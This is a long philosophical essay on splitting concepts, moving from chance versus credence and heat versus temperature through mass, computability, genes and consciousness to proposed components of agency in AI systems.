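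Richard Pettigrew instead starts from accuracy. In one version of his argument, the ideal credence in a proposition is its chance. In another, the ideal credence is 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and he adds Chance Dominance. This principle rules out an option if some alternative has a higher expected value under every possible assignment of chances and no third option beats that alternative in the same way.

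As an example of the second version, suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, 0.5 that it is 0.3, and 0.6 that the coin lands heads. She violates the principle, since her credence in heads should be 0.5. We can measure her inaccuracy on two propositions, that the coin lands heads and that its chance of heads is 0.7. For each one, we square the distance of her credence from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false, and then we add the two squares. We can compare her with someone whose credences, 0.512 in heads and 0.53 in a chance of 0.7, fit the principle.

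| Actual chance of heads | Expected inaccuracy, credences 0.6 and 0.5 | Expected inaccuracy, credences 0.512 and 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| 0.3 | 0.550 | 0.536 |

The second pair of credences does better whichever chance is the actual one, so Chance Dominance rules out the first. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* shows more generally that, for a wide class of measures of inaccuracy, anyone who violates Ismael's rule has an alternative that is better in this way, and anyone who obeys it has none. Her rule is equivalent to Lewis's principle if undermining is impossible.

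The mathematics is secure, but the argument starts from a norm that already gives chance a special authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia article concedes that a full justification would have to explain why someone who doubts that chances should guide her should care that every possible chance assignment favours one option. *Chance, Credence and Circles* (2017) argues that Pettigrew's preferred version may in one sense be circular, and that its premises go beyond the usual principles linking chance and credence. Bradley's *Chance as a guide to life* (2025) starts instead from the norm that, of two acts with the same two possible outcomes, one should choose the act that gives the preferred outcome a higher chance. Given weak conditions on rational choice, this norm implies a version of Lewis's principle, though the converse fails. Someone who doubted that chance should guide belief would presumably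 also doubt that it should guide choice. These derivations show how norms about chance are related, but they don't answer Strevens's doubt.

### Exchangeability

De Finetti did not believe in chances and did not need the Principal Principle, because his theorem recovers the calculations about an unknown chance from credences about the tosses alone.

Credences about a series of tosses are *exchangeable* if they depend on how many heads and tails the series contains but not on their order. Two heads followed by a tail, for example, must receive the same credence as a tail followed by two heads. W. E. Johnson studied this condition in 1924, and Carnap later imposed it on degrees of confirmation. De Finetti proved that if someone's credences are exchangeable for series of every length, then her credence in any particular series of n tosses with k heads equals

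∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

Here p ranges from 0 to 1, and μ is a set of weights, adding up to 1, that her credences determine uniquely. Her credences are exactly those of someone who obeys the Principal Principle, thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance p, and has credences about p given by μ.

In de Finetti's version of the earlier coin example, a person who has never thought about chance has a credence of 0.29 that the first two tosses will both land heads, 0.29 that both will land tails, and 0.21 in each of the two mixed orders. Her credence in heads on the first toss is 0.29 + 0.21 = 0.5. After one head, her credence in another is 0.29/0.5 = 0.58, as before. If her credences about longer series follow the same pattern, μ puts half its weight on 0.3 and half on 0.7. A believer in chance would call these weights the person's opinions about the coin's chance of landing heads, but de Finetti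 could treat them as a summary of her opinions about coin tosses.

The theorem requires that the series could go on indefinitely. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball, and someone draws both without replacement. The two possible orders are equally likely, so her credences are exchangeable, but no mixture of fixed chances can reproduce them. A mixture could give two reds zero probability only if p, the chance of red, were certainly 0, and could give two blues zero probability only if p were certainly 1, so it can't do both.

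The theorem also does not require anyone to have exchangeable credences. Someone who thinks that a coin wears down with use may reasonably care about the order of the results. A believer in chance can explain why exchangeability suits a particular coin by supposing that every toss has the same chance of heads and that no toss affects another, but de Finetti has to start from the judgement that order is irrelevant. The two approaches can still share the mathematics, and *Bayesian chance* (Harper, Chow and Murray 2012) argues for adding de Finetti's convergence results to Lewis's account.

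### The work a bridge principle does

The Principal Principle lets us use observations as evidence about chance, the part of the split concept that nobody can observe directly. For example, we cannot see that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but we can see seven heads in ten tosses, which is evidence for that chance. If a split left one part without such a link, that part would be well defined, but we would have no way to find out when it applied.

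A bridge principle can also restore sound inferences that relied on the old concept. Before the split, a gambler could reason that a die is symmetrical, that the probability of a six is therefore 1/6, and that £1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £6 on a six. After the split, this reasoning equivocates, because the symmetry supports a claim about chance and the fair price depends on credence. The Principal Principle restores the inference by allowing the gambler to move from a chance of 1/6 to a credence of 1/6. It does not support the reverse inference, from a credence of 1/2 to a chance of 1/2, although the single concept made both look equally good. The person with the 0.3-or-0.7 coin has a credence of 1/2 in heads, but she should be almost certain that the proportion of heads in a long series will be close to 30 or 70 per cent.

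A third function is to rule out combinations that the separate definitions allow. Someone with no inadmissible evidence cannot reasonably be certain that the chance of heads is 0.7 and have a credence of 0.2 in heads. Lewis also used the principle to derive constraints on chance itself, such as that chances obey the probability axioms and that past events no longer have any chance of having gone otherwise. In the case of undermining, the principle gave philosophers a reason to revise a theory of one of the two concepts it connects.

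The Principal Principle connects chance and credence, but they are still separate senses of "probability", so a bridge principle between two concepts is not evidence that they are parts of a whole.

Bridge principles also differ in what would count against them. The Principal Principle is a norm. If psychologists found that most gamblers expect tails after a run of heads even when they know the coin is fair, they would have found a common mistake, not evidence against the principle. A case in which following a norm would be unreasonable or impossible does count against it, and undermining seems to be such a case.

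A measurement could refute an empirical law, such as the one that connects the heat a body absorbs with its rise in temperature. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do. For example, if a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads on each of 1,000 independent tosses, the chance of getting between 450 and 550 heads is above 99.8 per cent. No experiment could refute that, though one could show that a particular coin's tosses are not independent, in which case the theorem would not apply to them. Theorems that connect parts of agency likewise apply only where their assumptions hold.

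## Heat, mass, genes and computability: when dividing a concept helped and when it was not needed

Scientists had to distinguish heat from temperature before they could state a law connecting the heat a body absorbs with its rise in temperature. Joseph Black, a Scottish physician and chemist, drew the distinction in lectures he began giving at Glasgow in 1757. He published nothing on heat himself, but *After chemistry and electricity, heat* reports that students' notes of his lectures were circulating by 1767. John Robison published the lectures from Black's manuscripts in 1803.

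### Quantity and intensity of heat

Iron, wool, cork and water left for a day in an unheated room will all give the same thermometer reading. The Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave inferred that equal volumes of any materials then contain equal amounts of heat, and his contemporary Pieter van Musschenbroek said the same of a cubic foot of gold, air or feathers. Black objected in his *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* that they were confusing the quantity of heat in a body with its "strength or intensity", which is what a thermometer shows.

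Other people thought that the heat needed to warm a body depended on its quantity of matter, so a dense liquid would need more heat than the same volume of a light one. An experiment Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit had done for Boerhaave counted against both opinions. Fahrenheit mixed water with mercury, which is more than 13 times as dense. Black explained the result with round numbers. Suppose someone mixes equal volumes of water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 degrees. The mixture would settle at 125 degrees if equal volumes needed equal heat, and between 146 and 147 if equal weights did, but it settles at 120.

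The mercury has cooled by 30 degrees and the water has warmed by only 20. Black assumed that the water gained exactly the heat that the mercury lost. The heat that warms a measure of water by 20 degrees would then warm the same measure of mercury by 30, so mercury needs two-thirds as much heat per degree. The same ratio fits other mixtures. If the water starts at 150 and the mercury at 100, the water cools by 20 degrees and the mercury warms by 30, so both settle at 130. Three measures of mercury need as much heat per degree as two of water, so a mixture in those proportions settles at 125 whichever liquid starts at 150.

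This reasoning leads to a general law. Equal measures of water at 100 and 150 settle at 125, which suggests that water takes the same amount of heat for each degree in that range. The heat needed is therefore proportional to the change in temperature. Two pounds of water need twice as much heat as one pound, so it is also proportional to mass. What remains is a constant for each substance, its *specific heat* c:

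Q = mcΔT

where Q is the heat absorbed, m is the mass and ΔT is the rise in temperature. When two bodies mix and lose no heat to their surroundings, one body's loss equals the other's gain, so

m₁c₁(T₁ − T) = m₂c₂(T − T₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are the starting temperatures and T is the final one.

The figure of two-thirds was too high. On modern values, mercury needs about 0.45 times as much heat per degree as the same volume of water, so the mixture in Black's example would settle near 116, even further from what either of the older opinions predicted. The Scottish doctor George Martine had come closer to the modern ratio with a cruder experiment. He placed equal volumes of water and mercury in front of a fire and found that the mercury warmed almost twice as fast and also cooled faster. According to Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, the accepted theory implied that mercury should warm and cool 13 or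 14 times more slowly than water. Black reasoned that the fire gave both liquids heat at the same rate, but the mercury needed less of it.

### Heat without a change in temperature

When Black began to lecture, the usual view was that ice at its melting point needs only a little more heat to turn into water. He pointed out that a thaw would then melt a winter's snow within minutes and cause terrible floods. But snow can take weeks to melt, and an ice-house will keep ice all summer. Melting ice absorbs heat quickly, as anyone who touches it can feel, but the water that runs off is no warmer than the ice. Black called the heat that disappears in this way *latent*.

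Black measured latent heat by hanging equal weights of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. In one of Fenby's examples, the water warmed by 14 °F an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt, so melting it required as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 140 °F. Black also mixed ice with an equal weight of boiling water and obtained water at 50 °F. The boiling water had cooled by 162 degrees. Warming the melted ice from 32 °F to 50 °F accounted for 18 of these, leaving 144 for the melting. The average of the two results is within about 2 per cent of the modern value.

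Temperature can also rise when no heat enters. Fahrenheit had left water in small glass globes outdoors in frost, and it cooled to six or seven degrees below freezing but remained liquid. When he shook a globe, part of the water froze at once and the temperature jumped to 32 °F. The surrounding air was colder, so it could not have warmed the water. Black concluded that the water had released its latent heat as it froze.

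In the winter of 1782–83, Antoine Lavoisier and Laplace measured heat without reading a thermometer. They put warm objects into a vessel lined with ice and weighed the water that ran out. Because the ice and meltwater stayed at the freezing point, they could calculate the quantity of heat from the weight of the water alone.

Black could do all this without knowing what heat was. He leaned towards the view that it was a substance, while others thought it was a motion of particles, and he stressed that people could measure it in either case. Both camps wrongly assumed that heat is conserved. Rubbing two cold sticks together warms them even though no heat flows in. In the nineteenth century, physicists replaced the conservation of heat with the conservation of energy. They now say that a body contains internal energy, and use the word "heat" only for energy that passes between bodies because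 one is hotter than the other. Black's "quantity of heat" therefore also had to be divided, but physicists kept his distinction between quantity and temperature.

### What the Florentine experimenters missed

A century before Black, the Accademia del Cimento in Florence studied heat systematically without making his distinction. The academy was active from 1657 to 1667, and its members called themselves the Experimenters. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey analysed their work in a 1983 study, which Carey (1988) summarises in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*.

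A single word for heat and temperature in an old text does not show that its author had a single concept. The author might have had only one of the two modern concepts, or might have had both but believed that heat and temperature always rise together and used one as a rough substitute for the other. Wiser and Carey therefore looked at how the concept was used in the Experimenters' theory. In that theory, "degree of heat" had the causal strength of a quantity of heat and the felt intensity of a temperature, and the context shows that it sometimes meant one and sometimes the other. The Experimenters never measured the two separately or asked how they were related.

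Fenby describes a 1667 experiment in which they tried to find the degree of heat that keeps tin melted by putting molten tin into water and measuring how much the water warmed. But a larger piece of tin would have warmed the water more, even though tin melts at the same temperature whatever its size. If they wanted a temperature, they measured something closer to a quantity of heat.

The undivided concept of heat probably also kept the Accademia del Cimento's experimenters from discovering latent heat. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, they used melting ice as a reference point for their thermometers, at 13.5 degrees on the 50-degree scale. They therefore knew that a thermometer in melting ice stays at one mark. To discover latent heat, they would also have had to ask how much heat the ice absorbed while the reading stayed the same, which is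 hard to ask if you treat absorbing heat and getting hotter as the same thing.

The missing distinction may not be the whole explanation. In *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, Boschiero uses unpublished letters and manuscripts to argue that the academicians designed only experiments they could interpret in favour of their own natural philosophy. They may have ignored some questions because the answers would not have helped either side.

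The computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) raised a different doubt in a letter to Carey. Everyone knows that a little cold water hardly changes the temperature of a lot of hot water. Making sense of this requires an *extensive* quantity, which adds up when bodies are put together, and an *intensive* one, which does not. McCarthy asked how the Experimenters managed to stay confused. A partial answer is that the amount of water can serve as the extensive quantity. The temperature of a mixture of hot and cold water is the average of the two temperatures, weighted by the amounts of water, so one can calculate it without a concept of an amount of heat. This method fails when the liquids are different, as with water and mercury.

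McCarthy's example of a confused concept was an imaginary law against attempting to bribe a public official. Courts apply the law for 20 years before one lawyer argues that his client didn't know the man was an official, and another argues that the official's term had just expired. Nobody has to decide exactly what "attempting to bribe a public official" means until such cases arise.

### Newtonian mass

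In Newtonian mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same however fast it moves. In special relativity, no single quantity satisfies both statements. *Proper mass*, m, is the same for every observer. *Relativistic mass*, M, depends on the body's speed v relative to the observer:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is now the speed of light. The body's momentum is Mv, not mv. So relativistic mass satisfies the Newtonian equation for momentum but changes with speed, while proper mass is constant but does not satisfy the equation. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, M is 1.25 times m. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion.

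The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact of the matter about whether Newtonians meant relativistic mass or proper mass by "mass". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the word partially referred to both. Field's theory still allows much of what Newtonians said to be true. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings of "mass", and false if false on both. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true on either reading. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass but false of proper mass, so Field counts it as neither true nor false.

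Physicists often say that Newton's mass was proper mass, m. Lang, in *Lecture 12*, argues for this on the grounds that the relativistic formula for momentum reduces to mv at low speeds. But relativistic mass, M, approaches m as the speed falls, so Mv also reduces to mv, and the argument does not favour either reading. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, also denies that the word changed its reference, because he takes mass to be a characteristic property of the object. This favours proper mass, provided that being such a property mattered more to Newtonians than satisfying the equation for momentum. They had no occasion to choose between these criteria, since in every case they could measure, the same quantity appeared to meet both.

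Physicists have since found little use for relativistic mass, one of the two quantities. The physicist Strassler explains that people like it because it seems to leave Newton's equations F = ma and p = mv unchanged. The momentum equation does still hold if m is replaced by the relativistic mass M, but F = Ma holds only for a force at right angles to the motion. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, making a body go faster takes about 1.56 times as much force as F = Ma predicts. In 1905 Einstein had defined one mass for acceleration along the direction of motion and another for acceleration across it. Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass* that Einstein later avoided relativistic mass and recommended using only rest mass, another name for proper mass. Relativistic mass is also a body's total energy divided by c², so physicists who already have the concept of energy don't need a second name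 for it.

Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that the definitions of theoretical terms are usually imprecise, and that scientists need to refine them only in the special cases where the imprecision leaves it unsettled what a term refers to. An astronomer calculating Jupiter's orbit in 1800 would have gained nothing by dividing the concept of mass.

### Computability, which did not split

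In the 1930s, logicians wanted an exact replacement for the idea of a function that a person could calculate by following fixed rules, with unlimited time and paper but no ingenuity. They wanted to prove that some problems cannot be solved this way, and such a proof has to cover every possible set of rules. An early candidate, the class of primitive recursive functions, was too narrow, because Wilhelm Ackermann had already described a function that can be calculated by rule but grows too quickly to belong to the class.

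The definitions that followed looked very different. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, which represents numbers as functions. The number 3 is the operation of applying a function three times, and adding 2 means applying it twice more. Alan Turing imagined a machine that moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. To add 3 and 2, it might start with three strokes, a blank square and two more strokes, then fill the blank with a stroke and erase the last stroke.

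By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that these definitions pick out the same functions. In outline, the proofs show how to encode the steps of one system in another, so that the second can simulate the first. Every general-purpose programming language can compute the same class of functions, ignoring the memory limits of real computers.

Equivalent definitions could all be too narrow in the same way. Church's proposal did not convince Gödel, but Turing's analysis of a person calculating on squared paper did. The person can distinguish only a limited number of symbols, take in only a few squares at a glance, and be in only a limited number of states of mind, so a machine can copy her step by step. Few logicians now doubt that the definitions capture the informal idea.

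Bar-Hillel and Carnap needed two measures of information because their requirements conflicted. Logicians had no reason to divide computability, since the requirements on it did not conflict. They do sort computable functions by how many steps each takes to calculate, but they still use the general concept, much as people who sort dogs into breeds still use the concept of a dog.

The agreement covers functions of whole numbers and of anything that whole numbers can encode. For functions of real numbers, mathematicians have conflicting definitions. They give different results for the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. Under one definition, a machine receives ever closer approximations to its input, so it cannot compute this function, because if the input is exactly 0, no approximation will rule out that it is slightly negative. Under another, a machine can compare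 two real numbers exactly in a single step, so this function is computable, though the exponential function is not. As with mass, whether the concept needs dividing depends on which cases it has to cover.

### Genes and consciousness

Researchers have divided other concepts without reaching the agreement that followed Black's work. The philosopher Lenny Moss argues that people who describe genes as carriers of information conflate two concepts. According to a review of his book, *Lenny Moss: What Genes Can't Do*, *gene-P* is a predictor of an organism's traits, and *gene-D* is a stretch of DNA that serves as a template for making RNA and proteins. A gene for blue eyes is a gene-P, because it predicts a colour without describing what any stretch of DNA does. A gene-D may supply a protein that many tissues use for different purposes, so it need not predict any particular trait. Moss objects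 to combining the two into the idea of a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for a trait, a composite he calls "held together by rhetorical glue" in a remark quoted in the Nature Institute's *Genesis of the Gene*.

Orgogozo (2016) describes a similar contrast between the Mendelian gene, which biologists detect through inherited differences between organisms, and the molecular gene. The two do not always have the same boundaries. For example, most Europeans who can digest milk as adults have a variant that lies inside a neighbouring gene, about 14,000 DNA letters away from the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. Tracing the inheritance of this ability would therefore lead to the variant rather than to the sequence that encodes the enzyme, which a molecular biologist would identify as the lactase gene.

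Griffiths and Stotz find three concepts of the gene instead of two: the instrumental gene of breeding experiments, the nominal gene (a well-defined sequence whose name helps biologists communicate), and a "postgenomic" gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that every attempt to reach a consensus has failed, whether the aim was to reduce the concepts to one or to keep several. Biologists can still breed plants and sequence DNA, so each concept works well enough for its own purposes. But unlike people who distinguish heat from temperature, people who divide the gene do not all arrive at the same concepts.

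The case of consciousness is even less settled. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished *phenomenal* consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it, from *access* consciousness, which a mental state has if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. He thought that researchers often set out to explain phenomenal consciousness and ended up explaining access. To show that phenomenal consciousness might occur without access, he described someone deep in conversation who suddenly notices that a drill has been running outside for some time. On Block's view, she was hearing it all along but had no access to the experience. For access without phenomenal consciousness, he had to imagine a patient who has no visual experience in part of his visual field but finds himself knowing what is there.

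An experiment by George Sperling in 1960 shows why such claims are hard to test. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They could name only about four of the twelve, though they said they had seen them all. If a tone indicated one row just after the letters vanished, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Block takes this as evidence that they experienced more letters than they could access. His critics reply that the letters were accessible for a moment, or that people had only a vague impression of most of them. Experimenters usually find out what someone experienced by asking, and people can report only what they can access, so it is hard to see what could settle the dispute. Block may be right that there are two concepts here, but that would not show that either property can occur without the other.

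### Counting only the successes

Johnson and Carey, in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, think splitting may be the most common form of conceptual change, though they do not claim to have counted cases. Their examples are Black's work and Galileo's distinction between average and instantaneous velocity. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, also describes other kinds of change. In one, Galileo merged two of Aristotle's concepts, natural motion (such as a stone's fall) and violent motion (such as its flight when someone throws it). In another, Newton realised that weight is a relation between objects rather than a simple property of one.

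Aristotle divided motion into natural and violent, and physicists gave up the division after nearly two thousand years. They also gave up Einstein's 1905 distinction between longitudinal and transverse mass. Failed splits like these seldom appear in lists of famous explications, so such lists cannot show how often splitting works. For example, six successful splits in a list of ten explications would be a 50% success rate if scholars had proposed 12 splits in all, but only 1% if they had proposed 600. Someone who wants to divide a new concept needs to know this rate, and nobody seems to have measured it.

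Whether an explication counts as a split also depends partly on which explicandum we choose. Carnap's account of temperature starts from *cold*, *warm* and *hot* and replaces them with one scale, so it is an explication without a split. Black's work on the same subject starts from a different explicandum and is a standard example of a split. The examples therefore support only the claim that successful explications sometimes split a concept, and computability shows that they need not.

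### A checklist for a successful split

The cases suggest five marks of a successful split. The list is derived from comparing them and is not an established test.

| Mark | Heat and temperature | Proper and relativistic mass | Gene-P and gene-D | Access and phenomenal consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part has its own measure | Weight of ice melted; thermometer | Yes, but one measure duplicates energy | Family histories and crosses; sequencing | Report and behaviour for access; none agreed for phenomenal |
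| Each part has its own laws | Conservation of heat, later of energy; bodies in contact reach one temperature | Proper mass is the same for all observers; relativistic mass is conserved, as energy | Mendel's ratios; the genetic code | Disputed |
| The parts vary independently | Melting ice; shaken supercooled water | Speed changes one and not the other | Often | Disputed |
| A bridge principle joins them | Q = mcΔT, with a separate rule for melting | M = m/√(1 − v²/c²) | Only case by case | None agreed |
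| Old puzzles turn out to be conflations | Slow thaws; mixtures of water and mercury | Whether Newton's mass depends on speed | Some, according to Moss | Yes, according to Block |

Chance and credence have all five marks, although most of our evidence about chance depends on the bridge principle. The definitions of computability lack the third mark, since the equivalence theorems show that a function computable under one definition is computable under all of them. This is why logicians treat them as definitions of one concept, even though each has its own mathematics.

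Black's results show how two parts of a concept can vary independently and still be linked by a bridge principle. The heat needed to raise a material's temperature by one degree depends on the amount and kind of material, and the rule changes when the material melts. There would be little reason to measure both heat and temperature if they always rose and fell together by the same rule, and we could learn nothing about heat from a thermometer if they were unrelated. A useful bridge principle specifies which factors, together with one part, determine the other.

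A distinction can have all five marks without both parts remaining in use. Proper and relativistic mass have all five, but physicists mostly dropped relativistic mass because it duplicated energy. Some marks are also harder to check than others. Almost anyone who proposes a distinction will think it dissolves some old puzzle, so the last mark is weak evidence unless other people agree that there was a conflation. Independent variation is harder to fake because it requires actual cases, and Block had to imagine one of his.

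The list comes from a few well-known cases and shares some of their bias, so a concept that nobody used to compile it would test it better. The list also suits splits into senses better than splits into components, because it does not test whether the parts make up the original concept. Heat and temperature meet every condition on the list, but nobody can recombine them into the Florentines' "degree of heat", and no theory after Black's has needed that concept.

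## Proposals for dividing agency, and what they divide

In everyday speech, an agent is someone who does things, rather than someone things merely happen to. A swimmer who dives into a pool is acting, but a bystander who slips and falls in is not. According to the standard philosophical theory, which Donald Davidson put forward in 1963, the difference lies in what causes the movement. The swimmer's desire to cool down and her belief that the water is cold give her a reason to dive and cause her to do it. The bystander may have had the same desire and belief, but they did not cause the fall.

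Many philosophers now add intentions to the theory. As *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains, Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. A person who wants a soda may reasonably resist the desire, but if she intends to buy one and never tries, without reconsidering, something has gone wrong. Others think people can act without any prior intention. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of someone who jumps up to dance on hearing music.

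### Where verdicts conflict

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, so a thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves the stronger sense of agency for systems that organise their action around an aim, which excludes the thermostat because it only reacts.

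Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts much of what it does. Chess programs do well by this standard, since a player who assumes that the program wants to capture her queen can often guess its next move. Someone who thinks agency depends on inner states would instead look inside the program and find a representation of the board and a score for each position. They would then have to decide whether these are enough like a belief and a desire.

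A language model that only answers prompts does nothing until someone writes to it, and its answers change the world only if a person acts on them. Engineers can connect the same model to a web browser and a payment system, and companies sell such systems as agents. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that even leading AI companies define the word differently. OpenAI's definition requires a system to accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own process and its use of tools. Suppose a program files expense claims without supervision, calling a language model in a fixed sequence of steps. It seems to meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

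A tree grows towards the light and sends its roots towards water. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, attributes minimal goal-directedness to all living things, including bacteria, so he would count a tree as an agent in a very thin sense. On the standard theory, a tree is an agent only if it has beliefs and desires. Christian List and Philip Pettit count companies as agents, partly because social scientists successfully predict what companies do by ascribing beliefs and goals to them. Someone who thinks only a creature with a single mind can act will say that a company's employees act but the company does not.

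Much of this disagreement would disappear under Chalmers's test, which bars the disputed word. Without the word "agent", everyone can agree that a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C and never compares one plan with another. A few disputes would remain, such as whether a chess program's score for a position is anything like a desire. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports the criticism that a theory of agency for AI systems should be based on observable behaviour, without reference to mental states. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require mental states either. They think a robot can cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without humanlike beliefs about the room.

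### The proposed lists

People who disagree about these cases tend to point to different properties, and several researchers have tried to list them. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) named four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but declined to draw a line between agents and other systems. The characteristics are goal-directedness, long-term planning, directness of impact (affecting the world without a human in between) and underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how). On this account, a system that can produce a literature review from only a topic is more agentic than a search engine, whose user has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text.

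Dung adopted goal-directedness and planning, renamed directness of impact "efficacy", and added autonomy and intentionality (acting for reasons). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions from computer science and chose autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) wanted to measure agency separately from intelligence, because a benchmark that counts completed tasks measures both together. They chose preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation and goal persistence.

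Lassiter and Bent organise their compendium of tests around five dimensions. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) uses seven and scores a system on each one twice, once when it has a task and once when it is idle.

Two further lists come from discussions of AI safety. One, from 2020, has six abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (judging plans by their outcomes), scale (sensitivity to distant effects), coherence and flexibility. The other, from 2024, divides agency into goals, planning capacity, situational awareness and implementation capacity (the means to carry out a plan).

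The table compares these lists with the five parts in this division of agency. A dash means that a list has no separate item for that part.

| List | Goal-directedness | Planning | World-modelling | Autonomy | Coherence | Outside the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six abilities (2020) | Consequentialism; scale | Planning; flexibility | — | — | Unity behind a single plan | Self-awareness |
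| Chan and colleagues | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Partly, in long-term planning | Partly, in underspecification and directness of impact | — | Effects on the world |
| Four-part division (2024) | Goals | Planning capacity | Situational awareness | — | — | Implementation capacity |
| Dung | Goal-directedness | Planning | Partly, in high-level goal-directedness | Autonomy | — | Efficacy; acting for reasons |
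| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity | — | — | Autonomy | — | Efficacy; generality |
| Boddy and Joseph | Goal persistence | — | — | Independent operation | Partly, in preference rigidity | — |
| Lassiter and Bent | Goal-directed behaviour | — | Partly, in environmental interaction | Autonomy | Consistency over time | Learning; effects on the world |
| Presgraves | Goal formation | Partly, in goal formation | Partly, in environmental agency | Cognitive autonomy | — | Self-awareness; persistence; social and creative agency |

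None of the eight lists consists of exactly these five parts. All of them involve goals, but only the 2024 division has a separate item for knowledge of the environment. None includes coherence in the sense of decision theory. Preference rigidity comes closest, but a system that always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have rigid but incoherent preferences. Coherence belongs among the five because decision theorists have an exact account of it and because arguments about how advanced AI systems will behave often rely on it.

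Efficacy is missing from the five because it depends heavily on a system's circumstances. An engineer who gives a language model access to email increases its efficacy without changing how it chooses. On Dung's account, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on everything else.

Leaving out acting for reasons is a greater loss, because that is what the standard theory is about. Dung suggests that acting for reasons requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them. The five parts together might therefore make up a less demanding concept than the one Davidson had in mind.

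### Five working definitions

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a tendency to bring about some outcome explains or predicts a system's behaviour. A bacterium that reliably moves away from harmful chemicals is goal-directed to some degree, but in Dung's view a pocket calculator is not goal-directed at all, because it does not continually seek out or maintain any state.

*Planning* means choosing actions by evaluating the predicted results of alternative sequences of actions. A chess program plans when it compares lines of play several moves deep, whereas a thermostat just turns the heating on whenever the room is too cold. Dung's definition is narrower because he requires the system to have learned at least some of the connections between means and ends, which excludes a chess program whose programmers wrote every rule by hand.

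*World-modelling* means having an internal structure that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to one's own actions. A self-driving car has such a model if it estimates where a cyclist will be in two seconds and how much room braking would leave. A simple robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits something has no such model. Lassiter and Bent call this a reactive design, which links conditions to actions without representing the environment.

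*Autonomy* is independence from outside control. A program that plays a video game for hours with nobody directing its moves is autonomous in that sense, while a drone that a pilot steers by radio is not. This definition is provisional because "outside control" can mean several things.

*Coherence* is consistency among choices or preferences, as defined by the axioms of decision theory. Under one axiom, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Suppose three directors rank three factory sites, one in the order A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each director satisfies this axiom, but if the board votes on the sites two at a time, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, and so violates the axiom.

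### How components combine

Some disputes about agency do involve different senses of the word. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, as an attorney does for a client. In Russell and Norvig's sense, an agent needs only sensors and effectors. There may also be other kinds of agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) objects that a profile of scores can show how much of each capacity a system has, but not what type of agency it has.

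However, the listed parts are mostly components of agency. "Probability" sometimes meant chance and sometimes credence, but someone who calls a cat an agent doesn't mean "planner" on one occasion and "world-modeller" on another. Dung says that his five dimensions jointly characterise agency, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call theirs constitutive properties.

This matters because a whole may need its parts in a particular arrangement. The standard theory itself has trouble specifying that arrangement. Suppose a party guest intends to drop a glass of wine to distract the other guests, but the intention makes him so nervous that the glass slips from his hand. The right mental states caused the right movement, yet he dropped the glass by accident. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reports that no attempt to specify the right kind of causation has yet ruled out all such cases.

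The same problem can arise with the five parts. Suppose a company's board has a clear goal and consistent preferences, its forecasters predict the market, its strategists compare detailed plans, and nobody outside controls it. But its managers never read the plans and make a profit by repeating what worked last year. The company has all five parts, but its plans do not guide what it does.

We also need a rule for comparing systems that have different amounts of each part. For Dung, a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. Otherwise, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If the five dimensions were independent and systems never tied, one system would score higher on all five in only one pair in 16. The dimensions are probably correlated, so the rule would rank more pairs, but many would remain unranked.

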